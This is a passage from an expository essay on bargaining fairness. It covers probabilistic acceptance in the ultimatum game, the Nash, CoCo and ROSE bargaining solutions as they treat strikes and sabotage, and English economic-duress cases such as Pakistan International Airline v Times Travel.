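*Cooperative Oracles*, a later mathematical treatment, gives each player a set of outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited. It proves that, under certain conditions, these sets always overlap, and the players then choose an outcome from the overlap that cannot be made better for one without being made worse for the other. In one example, both would score 1 by always cooperating, but each thinks it fair to score 1.1 and limit the other to 0.8. If a player scores less than 1.1, they lower the other's limit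 by a tenth of the shortfall. If both end up with *u*, then *u* = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − *u*), which gives about 0.77. Because each claimed an extra 0.1, both score nearly a quarter less than they would have by always cooperating.

Armstrong replied to Yudkowsky with a less wasteful rule, in which each player's idea of fairness determines only what the other player gets. She thinks he should have 12 and he thinks she should have 11, so those are the amounts they get. Both prefer this to 10 for her and 11 for him. Another reader objected that he would get 12 however badly she did, so he would lose nothing by claiming that her fair share was even lower, and even a slightly spiteful player would do that. Under Yudkowsky's rule, he would lose something by making that claim. The same reader admitted that penalising him in this way looks like blackmail, but thought it acceptable when he loses nothing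 by complying and she loses almost nothing from the threat.

### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

A responder in the ultimatum game can apply the rule by leaving her answer to chance. If she thinks $5 is fair and the proposer offers $4, accepting gives her $4 and the proposer $6, while rejecting gives them both nothing. Accepting with some probability between 0 and 1 gives expected payoffs between these two outcomes.

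In the prisoner's dilemma, she could accept (11, 13) with a probability of 80 per cent and otherwise fall back on (8, 8), as a reader of the 2013 post suggested. His average score would be 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as at her fair point, and hers would be 10.4. He would neither gain nor lose by holding out for 13, so she should accept slightly less than 80 per cent of the time to make holding out worse for him.

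For the ultimatum game, let *T* be the total, *F* the responder's fair share and *x* an offer below *F*. The proposer keeps *T* − *x* if she accepts, so if she accepts with probability *p*, he expects *p*(*T* − *x*). By making a fair offer he would get *T* − *F*. His unfair offer is therefore the worse choice if

*p* < (*T* − *F*)/(*T* − *x*).

This is called probabilistic acceptance. With $10 to divide and a fair share of $5, the responder accepts $4 with a probability just under 5/6 and $1 with a probability just under 5/9. The table lists the limits she has to stay just below and each player's expected payoff at those limits.

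| Offer | Limit on *p* | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Both expect under flat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 5/6 (83%) | $5.00 | $3.33 | $0 |
| $3 | 5/7 (71%) | $5.00 | $2.14 | $0 |
| $2 | 5/8 (63%) | $5.00 | $1.25 | $0 |
| $1 | 5/9 (56%) | $5.00 | $0.56 | $0 |

A responder who flatly refuses anything under $5 gives the proposer just as good a reason to offer $5 as one who uses probabilistic acceptance. But if the proposer offers $4 because he honestly thinks it fair, flat refusal leaves both with nothing, whereas probabilistic acceptance gives them more than $8 between them on average. Arbital points out that two people who flatly refuse unfair offers could lose everything because one thinks the fair share is $5 and the other thinks it is $4.99.

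To keep her chance of accepting below the limit, Yudkowsky suggests raising the fraction to the power of 1.01. A proposer who offers $1 then expects about $4.97, only three cents less than he would get from a fair offer. That is enough to deter him if he knows exactly whom he is facing, but it may not be if some responders are more lenient. In Arbital's example, she accepts $3 70 per cent of the time, which gives him an average of $4.90, but some others accept it 90 per cent of the time, which gives him $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is that lenient and he cannot tell them apart, he does better to offer everyone $3. She then has a reason to reject $3 more often.

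The people in the experiments rejected low offers much more often than the formula requires. They accepted $2 only 27 per cent of the time, when the formula allows anything under 62.5 per cent. But some were too lenient about $4. By Arbital's reading of a graph, people who did well on a test of whether they think twice about intuitive answers accepted $4 about 92 per cent of the time. A proposer would make more on average by offering them $4 ($5.52) than by offering them half ($4.95).

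*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an attempt to use the method at work. Before a pay review, the manager of a risk analytics team told their boss that they would certainly stay if they got the top rating. The chance would fall to 90 per cent with an average rating, 70 per cent with a below-average one and 50 per cent if the company put them on a performance improvement plan. They got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. We cannot tell whether the announcement affected the rating. The boss did not see the die, and someone who likes their job has good reason to ignore a bad roll. One reader warned that in a workplace less used to thinking about risk, the same announcement could permanently damage trust.

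Another reader pointed out that a calculating proposer will offer no more than he would if the responder refused anything below half, and that an overconfident one may make a low offer and hope she accepts it. Both points are true, so the case for accepting unfair offers with some probability depends on how often people make them in good faith.

The proposer can use the same method against a responder who demands too much. If she rejects anything below $9, he can offer $9 with a probability just under 5/9 and $5 otherwise. Her expected payoff is then slightly less than $5, so she would have done better to ask for half. Arbital recommends this even against a robot that cannot change its demand, if somebody designed it to make that demand (opponents who commit in advance raise further problems). But a farmer should not turn down a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain, since nobody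 made it yield less to get something out of him.

### Where the fair share comes from

All this assumes that the bargainers already have an idea of what is fair. A responder who thinks she deserves $9 can put *F* = 9 into the formula and accept $5 just under one time in five. If the proposer gives in, she gets $9. If he offers $5 anyway, they each get about $1 on average. The formula works the same way for her as for someone who wants half, so we cannot use it to judge which of them is being reasonable.

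Yudkowsky acknowledged this in 2013 by asking readers to suppose they had a "magical" definition of a fair outcome. He argues in defence that once other people follow the rule, nobody gains by claiming more than others consider fair. This gives everyone a reason to look for a standard they can share, much as Schelling's bargainers stop at an even split because it stands out. But people could share a bad standard. If everyone thought responders deserved only $3, the same rule would let proposers keep $7. Arbital also concedes that nobody has derived the proposed solution from more basic principles of rational choice. Fairness is even harder to calculate when each side can harm the other, as in a strike.

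A related objection is that (12, 12) only looks equal. The scores are utilities, which represent how strongly each player prefers one outcome to another, and they have no common scale for comparison between people. We could multiply all of his scores by ten without changing any of his choices, and (12, 12) would become (12, 120).

Yudkowsky accepts this, but it affects only the choice of a fair point. Once that point is chosen, the rule depends on whether each player does better or worse than at that point, which is the same on any scale. The probability of acceptance doesn't change either, if we measure the other player's gains from the no-deal point. In the prisoner's dilemma it was (12 − 8)/(13 − 8), or 4/5. Multiplying his scores by ten gives (120 − 80)/(130 − 80), which is still 4/5.

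One reader proposed choosing as the fair point the outcome with the largest product of the two players' gains over the no-deal point. For (12, 12) the product is 4 × 4 = 16, compared with 15 for (11, 13) and 6 for (9, 14). Rescaling either player's payoffs does not change the ranking. However, the method takes the no-deal point as given, and a player may be able to improve his share by making that point worse for the other.

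The responder also has to know how much the other side stands to gain. In the laboratory she can subtract her share from $10, but the car seller has only the buyer's word for what the car is worth to him. If they split the true surplus evenly, he pays $6,500 and gains $1,500. If he convinces her that the car is worth only $5,600 to him, $5,300 looks like an even split, so she accepts it and he gains $2,700. She has applied the rule correctly but gets $1,200 less than an even split would have given her.

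### A proposer who can ask again

Probabilistic acceptance discourages unfair offers because the proposer risks losing everything. If he can make another offer after a rejection, he risks much less.

Suppose the responder treats each new offer as a separate game. The proposer can offer her $1, then $2 if she rejects that, and so on up to $5. They always agree in the end. With the probabilities in the table, he gets about $8.33 on average and she gets about $1.67. She would have done better by refusing everything under $5.

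She might decide that after rejecting one offer she will accept only a fair one. He can still start with $1, which she accepts about five times in nine, and offer $5 if she turns it down. That gives him about $7.22 on average and leaves her $2.78. Changing the probability won't fix this as long as there is any chance that she will accept a lower offer, because he can try it first and still get $5 later.

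After rejecting his offer, she could refuse to deal with him at all, even on fair terms. This removes his reason to start low, but it also rules out some good agreements. A buyer may come back with a better offer because he has learned that the car is worth more than he thought, or because he tried elsewhere and did badly. She often can't tell him from a buyer who was testing her.

Alternatively, she could reject every unfair opening offer, explain her policy, and randomize only her answer to his last offer. This works only if she knows which offer is the last. A buyer who says "final offer" may not mean it, so she needs some other reason to believe him, such as a deadline that neither of them can move.

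She can accept low offers more often when delay costs more. Suppose that after a rejection the $10 shrinks to $8, which they split evenly, so the proposer gets $4 if she rejects his first offer. If he offers her $4, he gets $6 if she accepts, compared with $5 from a fair split. The low offer earns him less on average than a fair one if she accepts it with probability below (5 − 4)/(6 − 4), or just under half the time.

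The proposer may also be able to try someone else. Yudkowsky gives the example of a seller who responds to an unfairly low price by selling only half as many paperclips. This doesn't penalize the buyer if he can get the other half next door at the same price. The seller has to work out what the buyer will end up with from all the shops in town, not just from hers.

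## A strike, sabotage and the price of being able to do harm

In the ultimatum game, the experimenter decides what the players get if they fail to agree, but in a pay dispute the two sides partly decide this themselves. Suppose a firm and its workers' union can together make $10 million next year, after paying for materials and a basic wage just high enough to make the work worth doing. They have not yet agreed how to share it. The union can strike, in which case neither side makes anything. Its members could also break into the plant and destroy machinery, which would cost the firm a further $5 million and the union $1 million in fines.

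Most people think a settlement should reflect workers' power to strike but not their power to smash machines. The best-known mathematical theory of bargaining does not distinguish between the two.

### Nash's solution

The mathematician John Nash published the theory in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). The Nash bargaining solution, which one of Yudkowsky's readers suggested for choosing a fair point, picks the agreement with the largest product of the two sides' gains over the no-deal point. If the union would strike, the no-deal point is (0, 0), with the union's result first and all figures in millions. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25, compared with 24 for six and four and 21 for seven and three, so each side gets 5.

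Nash multiplied the gains because no other rule meets all four of these conditions. There must be no other agreement that both sides would prefer. The units used to measure each side's payoffs must not matter. Two sides in identical positions must do equally well. Removing an agreement they would not have chosen must not change the outcome.

People mostly dispute the last of these. Suppose a new law caps the union's share at 6. Nash's solution is still 5 each, because the sides were not going to choose a split that gave the union more than 6. But the union can no longer offer to drop a claim to 9 in exchange for the firm dropping the same claim. A rival rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Under that rule, the capped union gets 3.75 out of a possible 6 and the firm gets 6.25 out of a possible 10.

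When the two sides can pay each other money, Nash's solution simply splits the surplus equally. If the no-deal point is (*d*₁, *d*₂), the surplus is 10 − *d*₁ − *d*₂. The union gets *d*₁ plus half of that, which comes to

(10 + *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2,

and the firm gets the rest. Sabotage moves the no-deal point to (−1, −5). Measured from there the surplus is 16, so each side gains 8, and the union ends up with 7 and the firm with 3. The firm has paid an extra 2 although nobody has touched a machine.

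### When each side chooses its threat

In 1950 Nash took the no-deal point as given, but his *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) let the players choose it. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) describes the process for players who can pay each other. Each player first declares what he will do if the talks break down. The players then agree on whatever makes the most money in total and share the gain over the no-deal point equally. Only the difference *d*₁ − *d*₂ affects the result, so the union looks for the threat that makes it as large as possible, while the firm tries to make it small.

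Suppose the firm can threaten to blacklist the strikers with other employers. Blacklisting would lower the strikers' payoff by 3 and the firm's by 1. Each cell shows the no-deal point and then the settlement.

| | Firm threatens nothing more | Firm threatens a blacklist |
|---|---|---|
| Union threatens only to strike | (0, 0): they settle at 5 and 5 | (−3, −1): they settle at 4 and 6 |
| Union threatens sabotage too | (−1, −5): they settle at 7 and 3 | (−4, −6): they settle at 6 and 4 |

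The union does better by threatening sabotage whatever the firm does, and the firm does better by threatening a blacklist. They settle at 6 and 4.

In general, if carrying out a threat would reduce its maker's payoff by *c* and its target's by *h*, the threat is worth (*h* − *c*)/2 to its maker. Sabotage is worth 2 to the union, while a threat that would hurt the union more than the firm would have a negative value. Kohlberg and Neyman give an example in which one player would ordinarily get 1 and the other 5, but the first can leave them both with nothing. Nash's solution gives them 3 each. If carrying out this threat would also make the first player lose 1, his share drops to 2.5. Lloyd Shapley's older method gives him 3.5 in both versions because it ignores what he would lose by carrying out the threat.

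The firm might doubt that the union would spend 1 on smashing machines after the talks had failed. Kohlberg and Neyman accept that such a threat is not credible in a purely competitive analysis, but they think the players cannot ignore it when they are working out a joint settlement. Harsanyi and Selten say that threats of this kind are possible only if each player can commit himself to carrying them out, so the theory has to assume that he can. Kalai and Kalai (2011) quote the passage in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*.

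Under that assumption, Nash's solution predicts that threats will work, because a firm that believes it will otherwise lose 5 would rather settle for 3, and the union knows this. The exact figures also depend on the assumption that both sides expect to split the gain equally, and they are not findings about real strikes.

The theory also doesn't distinguish between kinds of threatened acts. Nash considered only how much the two players like or dislike the results of their strategies. A strike that lowered the union's payoff by 1 and the firm's by 5 would therefore be worth exactly as much to the union as sabotage with the same effects.

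### Is the result fair?

Kalai and Kalai recommend the same settlement to arbitrators as efficient and fair, and say they are not trying to describe how people behave. They call it the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, and calculate it by dividing a game into two parts. In the cooperative part, each player gets the average of the two players' payoffs, so their interests coincide. In the competitive part, each gets half the difference between his own payoff and the other's, so one gains what the other loses. A player's CoCo value is the best result in the cooperative part plus the result he can guarantee himself in the competitive part. For the union this is 5 (half of the 10) plus 1 (half the difference between −4 and −6), which again makes 6.

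The result often does look fair. In one of their examples, a player has no way to harm the other player. He can either do nothing or make a sacrifice that costs him $1 and brings the other player $3. Under the CoCo value, he makes the sacrifice in return for $2, which leaves each of them $1 better off.

The same value is harder to treat as fair when players can do harm. Kohlberg and Neyman use it to calculate how much the power to grant building permits is worth to a public official. The result may be a good estimate of the bribes he could collect, but nobody would propose it as his fair salary.

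*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* (2022), a LessWrong post by Diffractor, presses this point. If someone acquires a way of hurting you that he has no wish to use, and you would pay $1,000 to avoid being hurt that way, he is entitled to $500 under the CoCo value, which gives everyone a reason to invent nastier ways of hurting other people.

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), a short account of the Kalais' work, lists five conditions that only the CoCo value meets, so anyone who wants a different value has to give up at least one. Diffractor gives up the condition that having more options never leaves a player worse off. If two drivers are heading straight for each other and the first driver's car was built without a steering wheel, it makes sense for the second driver to swerve. Once the first car has a steering wheel, the second driver can ask the first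 to do some of the swerving, so the extra option can leave the first driver worse off. We may be willing to give way to someone who cannot help endangering us, but not to someone who can avoid it.

John Rawls objected more broadly in *A Theory of Justice* that giving people shares in proportion to their power to threaten is not a conception of justice at all. Someone who sees morality as terms that self-interested people all gain by accepting can answer that the powerful will reject terms that don't reflect their bargaining power. *Justice as Optimific Bargaining* tries to keep Nash's method and meet Rawls's objection. Its bargainers have equal bargaining power because they use a moral rule to choose their no-deal points, which they treat as rights. This seems a reasonable use of the mathematics, but whether sabotage counts then depends on the moral rule.

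There is also an economic reason to give threats less weight. So far the threats have cost nothing to prepare, so the two sides always had the full 10 to share. Suppose each side must spend 0.8 in advance to be able to carry out its threat. The union gains 2 by preparing sabotage and the firm gains 1 by preparing a blacklist, so both spend the money. The union ends up with 5.2 and the firm with 3.2, and they have wasted 1.6 between them.

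Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos study this problem in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (2002). In their model, people can invest in "guns", which improve their position if talks fail but leave less to share. They compare bargaining solutions that differ in how much influence they give the no-deal point. The argument also applies to strikes, since firms build up stocks and unions build up funds beforehand. Unlike guns, though, these stocks and funds aren't wasted if the strike never happens.

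### The ROSE value

Diffractor's replacement for the CoCo value, also from 2022, is the ROSE value (short for "random-order surplus extraction"). Each side tries only to do well for itself, rather than also trying to hurt the other as in the competitive part of the CoCo calculation, and we ask how much it could get if it moved first.

Suppose the union moves first and commits to an action, such as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The firm then chooses the response that is best for itself and makes no threats of its own. If another response would give the two of them a larger combined payoff, the union can pay the firm just enough to choose it without being worse off. So for any given action, the union can get the largest combined payoff that the firm's response could produce, minus the most the firm could get without being paid.

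Call the highest amount the union can take in this way *S*ᵤ, and let *T* be the largest total that the two sides could produce by any means. The firm, moving second, offers to cooperate fully as long as it keeps everything above *S*ᵤ, so it gets *T* − *S*ᵤ. We then repeat the calculation with the firm moving first and taking *S*_f, which leaves the union *T* − *S*_f. The ROSE value is the average over the two orders. For the union it is

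(*S*ᵤ + *T* − *S*_f)/2.

In the strike, *T* is 10. If the union moves first, it can demand all but a cent of this, because the firm gets nothing by refusing. If the firm moves first, it can do the same to the union. Averaging the two cases gives each side 5.

Suppose the union can also commit sabotage. When it moves first, it could already take all 10, and it cannot take more if the agreement can only divide the 10. When it moves second, it does what suits it best, so it would not wreck machines, because it would lose 1 and gain nothing. The split is still 5 and 5, whereas Nash's solution shifts to 7 for the union and 3 for the firm if the firm makes no threat of its own.

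Diffractor proved a more general result about what they call destruction games. If we take any game and give each player buttons that destroy the other players' payoffs, the ROSE values don't change. This holds even if players can press the buttons alongside any other action without reducing their own payoffs, and however high we set the limit on the damage. If the union presses a button that reduces the firm's payoff by 5, the largest total the firm's response could produce and the most the firm could get for itself both fall by 5. The union can take the difference between them, which stays the same. Under the CoCo value, the same button would gain the union 2.5.

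When one player can act and the other can only pay, Diffractor shows that the ROSE value is the only value that meets a short list of conditions, including immunity to these buttons. They have a similar argument for two players who can both act, but are less satisfied with the conditions it needs. For more than two players, the ROSE value averages over every order in which they could move.

### Threats that depend on the answer

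Most threats are conditional, unlike the buttons, which do the same damage whatever the victim does. The union intends to wreck the machines only if the firm refuses its terms, and Diffractor acknowledges that the ROSE value does not fully withstand such threats.

Suppose the firm could hire replacement workers and make 6 without the union. If the union moves first, it can take only 4, because the firm will not accept less than 6. If it moves second, it gets nothing. Its ROSE value is therefore 2. Now suppose the union's members can, without losing anything themselves, rig the machines to fail if the firm refuses the union's terms. The union can then take more than 4 when it moves first, because the firm would make less than 6 by refusing.

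| What the firm gets by refusing | Union's CoCo value | Union's ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (replacements run the plant) | 2 | 2 |
| 1 (the machines work badly) | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| −20 (the plant is ruined) | 15 | 5 |

Making the machines work badly helps the union as much under the ROSE value as under the CoCo value. But the CoCo value keeps rising with the damage, and in the last row the firm pays out 5 more than the work brings in. The ROSE value stops at 5, because the union cannot take more than 10 even when it moves first. The limit would be higher if the union could also demand the firm's savings. Diffractor says such threats are still rewarded, but in proportion to what the threatener gets out of them rather than to how terrible they are. They later described another candidate that avoids the problem, though much of it remained unfinished.

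One reader doubted that we should want a solution to withstand every conditional threat, because a householder who is ready to defend his gold against a thief is also making one. The policy test had the same problem with the woman who would kick and shout to keep her bag, and the ROSE calculation doesn't take ownership into account either.

### Bread that is already baked

Another reader raised an objection about people who can only withhold a benefit. Bob is a baker who has made a loaf, and he can give it to Alice or throw it away. He gains nothing from either option in itself, so under the ROSE value Alice only has to pay him one cent, which is enough to make him prefer giving her the loaf. The reader asked how an honest baker could make a profit.

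As an answer, the same reader suggested that Alice and Bob strike the bargain before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, he won't start without a promise of more than that, so Alice promises him $1.01. If she has only an even chance of wanting bread, she can promise to pay $2.02 on the days when she does. The calculation gets harder if she may want it a lot or only a little.

This shows how Bob can cover his costs but not how he can earn a living, since his profit is still one cent. If the loaf is worth $5 to Alice, she gains $3.99. Bob also has to find his customers before he lights the oven. Workers who have already trained for a job or moved to a remote town for it are in a similar position to Bob after he has baked, because the money they spent is gone whether or not they reach an agreement. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

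Sellers sometimes do better under the ROSE value. Diffractor says that a widget worth $5 to its owner and $13 to a buyer should sell for $9 if both have to agree on the price. This seller does better than Bob because she can name a price that the buyer must take or leave. Bob can only hand over the bread or bin it, though a real baker could also set a price. Similarly, the union got 5 in the strike because it could propose terms. If its members could only work or stay at home while the firm set their pay, its ROSE value would be 0. I see this as a serious weakness, because the value of withholding work depends so much on how we write down the game.

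### Withholding work and breaking machines

Before working out the ROSE value, Diffractor suggested a simpler change that separates strikes from sabotage more directly. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the two sides still split the surplus equally, but they measure it from a no-deal point where each does what is best for itself, given what the other does. Without an agreement on pay, the workers have no reason to turn up. They also have no reason to smash machines, because the talks have already failed and doing so would lower their payoff by 1. The no-deal point is therefore (0, 0). Diffractor argues that a side that picked its fallback only to frighten the other would regret the choice if the talks collapsed.

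This separates the two cases when no agreement is in force. But in many pay disputes, the old terms continue until the sides replace them. Suppose those terms give the union 2 and the firm 8. If the talks fail, the workers would rather keep working for 2 than strike and get nothing, so the no-deal point is (2, 8). These payoffs already total 10, so there is no surplus to split and the union stays at 2. A believable threat to strike would have brought it 5 under Nash's solution. But the strike is now a threat in the sense used here, because the workers would strike only to get better terms, and the reasoning that rules out sabotage also rules out the strike.

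The policy test gives the same two answers. If no agreement is in force, a firm known to refuse every deal would get 0 instead of 5, so under this test the union is proposing a trade. If the old terms are in force, a firm known never to give in to strikes would keep 8 instead of 5, so the strike counts as extortion. The test also counts sabotage as extortion in both cases, provided the union would not do damage it knew to be useless.

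One reader of Diffractor's proposal pointed out that it gives people a reason to change what they want before they bargain. A union could improve its position by recruiting members who enjoy breaking machines, much as a profiteer gains by learning to like loud music. The reader suggested basing the no-deal point on what happens when talks fail, but admitted that we never see the outcome of conflicts we avoid. There may also be several no-deal points where neither side wants to change its actions, and Diffractor has no settled way of choosing between them.

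A firmer reason for treating the two powers differently is that the workers own their labour but not the firm's machines. If these people had never worked there, the firm would have lacked their labour, but its machines would still be intact. A strike withholds something the firm had no claim to unless the workers had agreed to provide it, while sabotage destroys something the firm already owned. This also explains why a strike can be legitimate when the old terms are still on offer, provided the workers have kept the right to stop. On this view, the power to strike should count in full and the power to wreck the plant not at all. If the firm settles at 7 and 3 because it fears sabotage, the first 5 it gives up is a principled concession and the other 2 is capitulation.

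Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose the firm makes glass, and its furnace will crack if the workers walk out without warning. If the walkout also costs the workers 1 in fines, the no-deal point is (−1, −5), the same as for sabotage. The workers are only withholding work, yet the firm ends up worse off than if it had never hired them. If the workers announce the strike a week ahead, the firm can cool the furnace safely, and the union still has all the bargaining power that comes from its members' work.

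## An airline's ultimatum to a travel agent

Workers can usually stop working for a firm without taking anything that already belongs to it. A company can likewise stop supplying a customer once its contract allows. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court had to decide the legal consequences of using that freedom to make a customer give up money the customer may be owed.

Times Travel was a travel agent in Birmingham. Almost all its business was selling tickets to Pakistan on Pakistan International Airlines, the only airline that flew there directly from the UK. In 2012 the airline told the agent to sign a new contract or lose its agency. The agent signed, which meant giving up all its claims for unpaid commission. It later asked the courts to cancel the contract, arguing that it had signed under duress, and lost. Hodge and Burrows (2021) wrote the Supreme Court's two judgments in *Pakistan International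 Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd*. They agreed that the agent should lose but disagreed about what would have made the airline's pressure count as duress.

### What the agent gave up

The old contract let the airline end the agency at the end of any month with at least a month's notice. By 2012 several agents were in dispute with the airline over commission, but Times Travel stayed out of their lawsuits under pressure from the airline. On 14 September the airline gave all its UK agents notice that their contracts would end on 31 October and offered them new terms. Three days later it cut Times Travel's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60, which would soon have put the agent out of business. The airline was within its rights to take both steps. The father had asked to take a draft of the new contract away to read it properly and get legal advice, but the airline refused.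 The agent signed on 24 September.

The waiver covered three main claims. The trial judge later considered what each would have been worth without it.

| Claim | Approximate size | Did the airline owe it? | What the judge found about its good faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic commission of 9%, from late 2010 | £1,215,000 | Yes | It honestly believed this commission had ended |
| An additional commission, from mid-2008 | £250,000–£300,000 | No | It was right to dispute the claim |
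| Commission on fuel surcharges | £57,000 | Yes | The agent had not proved bad faith |

The figures leave out interest, and the agent had to give credit for about £435,000 it had already received from ticket sales.

Whether the new contract was an offer or a threat depends on the baseline, as it did for Nozick. The agent had no legal right to any tickets after October, so the airline was offering it something by that standard, but it was threatening the agent's living if the baseline is the ordinary course of business. The trial judge thought the whole purpose of the notice and the new terms was to make agents lose their claims. The airline also offered to reappoint them at once, so it probably did not want to be rid of them, which makes its ultimatum a threat in the sense used here. A reputation for refusing might not have saved Times Travel, because the airline was dealing with every agent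 in the country and could do without one.

Under the definitions used here, the agent capitulated when it gave up the first and third claims, since both were valid and it dropped them only because of the threat. But the court had to decide whether the agent could take its concession back, which is a separate question.

### Economic duress

If someone enters a contract under duress, the contract is voidable, which means that the person can cancel it. English courts long limited duress to threats against people and, in some cases, their goods. The man with the brick would fit easily into the older law. In the 1970s judges began to accept that a threat to someone's business could be enough, and they called this economic duress. It has three elements:

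- One side made an illegitimate threat or applied illegitimate pressure.
- That threat or pressure caused the other side to agree.
- The other side had no reasonable alternative.

Bird (2026), in *GB Europe Management Services Limited v RMH Asset GmbH*, distinguishes the second element, which concerns what actually moved this particular party, from the third, which concerns what a reasonable person would have seen as an alternative. The airline accepted that its pressure had caused Times Travel to sign and that the agent had no reasonable alternative. The parties disputed only whether the pressure was illegitimate.

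That was difficult to show, because the airline had threatened only to do what its contract allowed. The airline had breached the contract by not paying the commission, but the agent signed because it feared losing its tickets.

A threat to do something lawful can still be illegitimate. A blackmailer may have the right, and sometimes a duty, to tell the police what he knows. Burrows quotes Lord Atkin, who said in a 1937 case that the blackmailer has to justify "not the threat, but the demand of money". Judges therefore look mainly at the demand when the threatened act is lawful. In business, they generally treat a demand as justified if the person making it is only pursuing his own commercial interests.

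In a New Zealand case, three men who owned a tourism company received an unexpectedly high offer of 112 million Australian dollars for it. One of them, Murphy, held 6.2 per cent of the shares, which would have brought him about $6.9 million. He refused to sell unless each of the other two paid him a further $2 million, and they did. One of the two sued to get his money back and lost. The court called Murphy opportunistic but said he was entitled to act in his own interest. Like a responder in the ultimatum game, he could block a deal that everyone wanted, and nobody had a right to his consent. Burrows adds that the man who sued had the alternative of keeping his shares.

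### Does it matter whether the demand is honest?

The two judges disagreed about the implications of an earlier case involving stolen cigarettes. A supplier had delivered the cigarettes to the wrong warehouse, where thieves took them. The supplier honestly but wrongly believed that the customer had to bear the loss. It demanded the £17,000 price and said it would otherwise stop giving the customer credit, as it was free to do. The customer paid, then sued for duress and lost. Lord Justice Steyn called the supplier's honest belief "critically important".

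Burrows concludes that dishonesty would have changed the result. In his view, a company makes a demand in bad faith if it claims a debt that it does not genuinely believe it is owed, or demands the waiver of a claim to which it does not genuinely believe it has a defence. The debt or defence must also not exist in fact. If the demand is for a waiver, the company must also have deliberately made the other side more vulnerable. The airline did that by cutting the ticket allocation, so Burrows would have let Times Travel cancel the contract if it had proved that the airline knew it owed the commission.

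Hodge would have ruled against the agent even then. He finds only two kinds of case in which English courts have treated lawful threats as duress. In the first, someone uses their knowledge of a crime to get something for themselves. For example, a bank makes a father take on his son's debts by hinting that it will have the son prosecuted for forgery. In the second, someone who may be liable to another person uses reprehensible means to put that person in a weak position, then makes them drop their claim.

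The owners of the ship *Cenk K* did the second of these. They had agreed to carry scrap metal to China but broke the contract by hiring the ship out to someone else. They promised the charterers, whose cargo it was, a substitute ship and full compensation, so the charterers did not look for another ship. When it was too late to find one, the owners said they would provide the substitute only if the charterers waived all their claims. The charterers accepted under protest, and the arbitrators later released them from the waiver.

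The judges would decide these cases as follows:

| Case | Burrows | Hodge |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarette supplier honestly believes it is owed £17,000 | Payment stands | Payment stands |
| The same supplier knows it is owed nothing | Customer recovers the money | Payment stands |
| Airline honestly believes it owes no commission | Waiver stands | Waiver stands |
| The same airline knows it owes the commission | Agent can cancel | Waiver stands |
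| Owners of the *Cenk K* mislead the charterers | Charterers can cancel | Charterers can cancel |

Three other judges agreed with Hodge, so his narrower view was the majority's. The airline won on either view, because the agent had failed to prove bad faith.

Hodge argues that a monopolist may charge whatever it likes for a new contract. If the airline could lawfully have demanded £1.2 million in cash to renew the agency, it is hard to see why it could not demand the waiver of a debt of the same size. Burrows accepts that the cash demand would not be duress, but says the waiver is different if the airline knows about the debt, because it is then dishonestly removing a right the agent already has.

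The two demands also leave the agent in different positions if it refuses. If the agent has already received its commission, it can reject the fee and close with £1.2 million in the bank, but if it is still waiting for the money, it has to close first and then sue, with no income to pay its lawyers. By withholding the commission, the airline leaves the agent worse off if they reach no deal. But this is equally true when the airline is honestly mistaken, so it does not explain why honesty should matter.

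Burrows's reason comes from the law on settling disputes. Courts have traditionally upheld a compromise when both sides genuinely believed they had a case, even if one of them turned out to be wrong. This seems sensible, because if Times Travel could cancel any settlement by later proving that its claim was good, nobody would pay it much to settle.

Hodge also worries about proof. Companies often enter disputes unsure of their exact rights. Suppose the airline's lawyers had given it a 30 per cent chance of successfully defending the claim for basic commission. It would have expected to lose but still believed it had a defence, so on Burrows's definition it would not have been acting in bad faith. Burrows's test catches only a company that thinks it has no defence at all, and the threatened party has to prove that the company thought this. Burrows replies that judges are used to deciding what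 people believed, and that the more unreasonable a belief is, the more evidence they will want that anyone held it. He thinks Hodge's own test is less certain, because businesses cannot easily predict which lawful tactics a judge will call reprehensible.

Burrows's argument seems stronger. Someone who demands a waiver of a debt he knows he owes has no claim of his own, whereas an honest company is at least disputing who owes what. However, his test concerns the person making the demand, so it can't be used to determine whether the other side made a principled concession. Times Travel gave up a good claim because it was afraid of losing its business, and it would have done so whatever the airline believed.

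### A carrier that threatened to break its contract

Economic duress is much easier to establish when someone threatens to break a contract. In *Atlas Express Ltd v Kafco (Importers and Distributors) Ltd* (1989), Atlas had agreed to deliver basketware that Kafco was under contract to supply to Woolworths. The delivery price was £1.10 a carton, according to Case Judgments' *Atlas Express v Kafco*. Atlas then found that it had set the price too low and asked for a minimum of £440 a trailer load, the old price for 400 cartons. A trailer carrying only 200 would cost Kafco twice as much per carton.

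Kafco did not agree. Atlas then sent an empty truck with a letter saying the truck would leave empty unless Kafco accepted the new charge. Without deliveries Kafco would have gone out of business, so it signed, but it later refused to pay the extra. The court ruled for Kafco on two grounds: Kafco had agreed under economic duress, and Atlas had given it nothing for the extra money, since Atlas was already bound to make the deliveries.

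Both Kafco and Times Travel faced ruin if they refused. But Kafco had a right to the deliveries, which Atlas had already sold to it and was now demanding more money to make. Times Travel had no right to tickets after October.

Companies can still change their terms. Atlas could have explained its mistake and asked for more while continuing to deliver at £1.10. It could also have offered something new, such as faster deliveries. In *Wey Bridging Finance Limited v Adam Wayne Marlow & Anor*, a case about a property developer's loans, Stone (2026) found that the borrower had received something in return for agreeing to new terms. He paid less interest and had longer to repay, and the lender released his wife and his company from earlier loans. But the court in *Atlas Express* said that giving the party that yields some concession in return does not make illegitimate pressure legitimate.

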